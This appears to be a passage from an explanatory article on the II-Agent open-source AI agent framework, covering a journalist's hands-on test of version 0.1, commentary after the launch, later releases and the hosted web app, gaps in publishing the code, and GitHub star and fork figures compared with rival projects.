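Intelligent Internet ran its own benchmark tests, so even a small test by an outsider is useful. Li tried version 0.1 on two tasks and published the results on the technology site HackerNoon on 28 May 2025, eight days after the release. II-Agent built a simple game on its first attempt. It then failed four times to build a website about old Nokia phones, and nearly succeeded the next day.

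### Li's two tasks

The easy task was to recreate Nokia's Snake as a web game. Snake was among the company's examples, and programmers have published many versions of it. II-Agent produced a playable game styled like an old Nokia handset. When Li gave the same prompt directly to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model II-Agent used, the result looked similar but showed "Game Over" as soon as the player started. Li suspected a faulty collision check in an untested program. This is only one pair of runs, but it illustrates what a framework can add, since II-Agent's plan included a testing step and its tools let Claude run the code it had written.

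The harder task was to build a museum website with a picture, launch year and short description of each phone. Li changed the instructions after each failure.

| Attempt | Li's request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All Nokia feature phones, with sales figures | After a long time browsing, the agent met a slow page that timed out, and the run stopped |
| 2 | Only the top five phones, without sales figures | The agent researched the whole range anyway, reached Anthropic's rate limit and stopped |
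| 3 | A mock-up first, then research on five phones | The mock-up went well, but its web server needed a port that II-Agent was already using |
| 4 | The same, with a different port | The mock-up worked and the agent moved on to research, but it reached the rate limit again |
| Next day | The museum site again | The agent finished the site with five phones but could not launch it for a final test, so Li started it by hand |

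Only one of these faults looks like the model's. In the second attempt, Claude was told to cover five phones and did not.

Anthropic set the rate limit, which caps how much each account can send in a given period, and a customer with a higher limit might have finished the second attempt. But II-Agent made the limit easier to reach by sending the whole history with every model call. Version 0.1 also couldn't recover from rate-limit errors or page timeouts, so either of these temporary problems ended the task. A framework can handle a rate-limit error by waiting and sending the same request again. It can also return a page timeout to the model as the result of the tool call, so that the model can try another page.

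The port conflict was also a problem with the framework. Li could not interrupt the agent to change the port and had to start a new session. The failure at the end of the next day's run was probably a framework problem too. II-Agent seemed to have opened a new session and could no longer find the website's files.

Version 0.2, released two weeks after Li's article, addressed some of these problems. According to Intelligent Internet's release notes, users could now cancel or edit a prompt during a run, and the developers had improved error handling in some tools. The notes do not mention retrying after a rate limit.

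Li's test is weak evidence of how often II-Agent succeeds. II-Agent completed the museum task once in five attempts, if the last run counts as a success. Even if the five runs had been identical, that result would be compatible with a true success rate from about 0.5% to 72% at the 95% confidence level, and Li kept changing the prompt between runs. Li also did not give the task to Manus or any other agent, so the test cannot show whether II-Agent was better or worse than its rivals.

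A single run can still show a fault, and Li documented several. They don't contradict the company's GAIA score, because GAIA questions require short answers, while the museum task required a long piece of work with many chances for an error to stop it. Li saw the failures as typical of AI agents, which struggled to reduce a task's scope, reorder its steps or ask for help, and advised keeping a person involved.

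### Commentary that followed the launch post

Other write-ups relied on the company's description. In May 2025 the *Superintelligence* newsletter called II-Agent "a milestone" and the first open-source agent to reach the state of the art. It repeated the launch claims about benchmarks and transparency and reported no test of its own. It contrasted II-Agent with closed systems and praised the model behind it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without mentioning that Claude is also closed.

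*Exploring II-Agent*, a feature overview by Instant Consumer Technology Team, says the framework has production-grade stability and suggests that it could reduce several days of market research to a few hours, but gives no measurements for either claim. It also mentions some weaknesses, including heavy computing demands, a small community and a need for broader benchmarking.

On Hacker News, Mostaque's link to the launch post had two points and one comment a day later. The commenter asked, "Can anyone tell me who ii.inc actually is?"

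Software directories add little independent evidence, because they often summarise a project's README. In May 2026 one directory, SourcePulse, still described II-Agent as an interface to Claude models, eleven months after Intelligent Internet added models from Google and OpenAI. Other people may well have tested the agent and shared their results in videos or in chat groups such as the project's Discord server, where they are harder to find.

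### From a download to a hosted service

Intelligent Internet released two more numbered versions in July 2025. Version 0.3, on 7 July, simplified the setup and added a "reviewer agent" to help check the main agent's answers, which went unchecked in version 0.1. Version 0.4, on 29 July, could run several shell sessions at once and build complete web applications, with a database and hosting.

The next step was a website where people could use II-Agent without installing it. IQ.wiki's *Milestones* dates this web app to 1 October 2025, when it opened to people on a waiting list. In Intelligent Internet's *II-Agent Update*, the company explained that users had asked for less setup and more stability. The announcement highlighted three features:

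- **Users' own model keys.** Users could enter an API key from a model provider and pay that provider directly.
- **Isolated sandboxes.** The agent ran its commands in a cloud sandbox from the company E2B.
- **Hand-off to Codex.** II-Agent could pass programming work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

According to a mid-2025 version of Intelligent Internet's README, users could already enter their own keys and choose to run the agent locally, in Docker or in an E2B sandbox. The web app made these options available without an installation.

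In a hand-off, II-Agent keeps the overall plan and gives Codex a limited part of it, such as writing tests or connecting an outside service. Codex writes the code, and II-Agent checks the result. Intelligent Internet may have built this with codex-as-mcp, a program that makes Codex available through MCP, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The company's GitHub page includes a copy of the program. If II-Agent used it, each hand-off was an ordinary tool call.

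A hosted service is easier to use, but it weakens the case for II-Agent as software that users can audit. A hospital that uses the web app must send its documents through Intelligent Internet's service and trust the company to run the code it has published.

Intelligent Internet removed the waiting list later in October. Its *II-Agent Beta Now Open* also announced slide templates, a phone layout and closer coordination with Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

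Intelligent Internet next released II-Agent Chat, which let users switch between models within one conversation. The announcement is undated but lists Gemini 3 as an available model. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, so Chat probably appeared in late November or soon afterwards.

V1 is also undated, but Intelligent Internet must have announced it between mid-December 2025 and 18 April 2026. Its image tools include OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, which was released in mid-December, and the company's index of announcements places V1 before a post written on 18 April.

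V1 could connect to services such as Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar, and turn a research report into an interactive website. Users could save their own procedures as "skills" for the agent to repeat, and review a plan before the agent wrote any code. Reviewing the plan might have helped Li notice that the agent was about to research every Nokia phone. Intelligent Internet said V1 ran the same prompts in "a fraction of the time" but published no timings. The new connections also make mistakes more serious, since an agent with access to a user's email can do damage outside its sandbox.

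### When the code became public

For the first four versions, the code and the announcement arrived together. The company's later statements are harder to match with the repository.

| Version | Date | What the company said about the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 20 May to 29 July 2025 | Available on release |
| Web app, private beta | 1 October 2025 | Anyone could run the new II-Agent from the public repository "today" |
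| Web app, open beta | Later in October 2025 | The company was still "preparing the open-source release" |
| Chat | Probably late November 2025 or soon after | The company had published II-Agent's code on GitHub |
| V1 | Mid-December 2025 to mid-April 2026 | V1 would be available to everyone "in a few weeks" |

The two October statements conflict. If people could already run the new version from the public repository on 1 October, it is unclear what the company was still preparing to release weeks later. The earlier post may have referred to only part of the code, or to an older version.

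In June 2026, the latest tagged release in II-Agent's GitHub repository was still version 0.4. A tag identifies the exact code in a numbered release. Developers could download the current code, but they could not tell from the tags whether it was the V1 that the company had announced or tested.

There is good evidence that Intelligent Internet released newer code. A later copy of the repository, under another user's account, contains a version of the company's README that describes Chat and Gemini 3. *Showcase*, a page of the project's documentation, calls the source repository the "production repo" behind the product. The company also updated the public repository on 20 November 2025, two days after Gemini 3 appeared, and on 4 February 2026. Those dates would fit the publication of Chat and then V1, but they don't show what the company changed.

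The later copy of the repository has only 17 commits, very few for a project of this size. If the history is the company's own, its developers probably work in private and publish the results in large batches. The Apache licence allows this, but outsiders then have little chance to follow or influence the work while it is under way.

### Stars, forks and contributors

GitHub's public counts of stars and forks roughly indicate developers' interest. A star works like a bookmark, according to PrivacyTools' *Trending on GitHub*, and a fork is a copy of a repository under another account. The figures below come from Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects; two copies of Intelligent Internet's GitHub page; and *Intelligent-Internet/ii-agent*, a profile on beam, which tracks AI tools.

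| Date | Stars | Forks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | 2,405 | 351 | Ecosyste.ms |
| 3 December 2025 | 3,030 | 458 | Intelligent Internet |
| 25 March 2026 | 3,191 | 487 | Intelligent Internet |
| October 2026 | About 3,400 | 525 | beam |

About 70% of the stars and two thirds of the forks date from before 11 June 2025, 22 days after the launch. If nearly all the early stars came after the launch, II-Agent gained about 109 stars a day over those 22 days. It then gained between three and four a day until early December, and little more than one a day after that. Growth stayed far below the early rate even after the web app, Chat and V1 came out.

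In October 2026, beam listed nine contributors to II-Agent and rated the project as "stalling", although the last commit was about a month old.

OpenManus and Suna, the other open imitations of Manus, attracted far more stars.

| Project | June 2025 | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | 47,168 | – | About 59,000 |
| Suna | – | 19,563 | – |
| II-Agent | About 2,500 | 3,191 | About 3,400 |

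OpenManus had about 19 times as many stars as II-Agent in late June 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms and AIBars' *II-Agent Project Detailed Introduction*, and still about 17 times as many in November 2026, according to Star History's *FoundationAgents/OpenManus*. Suna had about six times as many as II-Agent in spring 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. Both projects also had more contributors than II-Agent. OpenManus had 62 in November 2026, and beam's *kortix-ai/suna*, from May, lists 90 for Suna.

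Timing explains part of the gap. OpenManus appeared on the same day as Manus, and its developers promised in the README that it had the same abilities and needed no invitation code. A week later it had 32,835 stars, according to Techgarden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2025). That is more than half its total in November 2026. The developers said they had built the prototype in three hours and called it "a simple implementation". People starred it that quickly because they liked the idea or wanted to follow the project, and few can have used it for serious work.

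Stars do not measure use, because a person can star a project without installing it or use it every day without starring it. People also rarely remove a star when they lose interest, so the total keeps growing even if the number of users falls. sourc.dev's *GitHub Stars* adds that people can game the count. GitHub therefore looked at forks, traffic and contributor growth as well as stars when it ranked new AI projects in *From MCP to multi-agents* (2025).

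Forks are not a reliable measure either. AgentScout's *GitHub AI Agent Repository Stars Tracker* (2026) treats a high ratio of forks to stars as a sign that people are contributing. II-Agent's ratio was about 15% in March 2026, not far below Suna's 17%. But II-Agent had 525 forks and only nine contributors in October, so most people who copied the code had no changes accepted into the project.

AgentScout ranked II-Agent 29th among AI agent projects, but the ranking can mislead because it counted only repositories with the exact label "ai-agent". It left out Suna, which had six times as many stars as II-Agent, because Suna used "ai-agents".

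When Intelligent Internet announced V1, it said that "thousands of builders" had used the beta for months to build apps, do research and automate work. The GitHub figures cannot be used to check this claim, because people can use the web app without visiting the repository. The company did not say how many thousands, or whether it counted everyone who had signed up or only those who kept using the agent.
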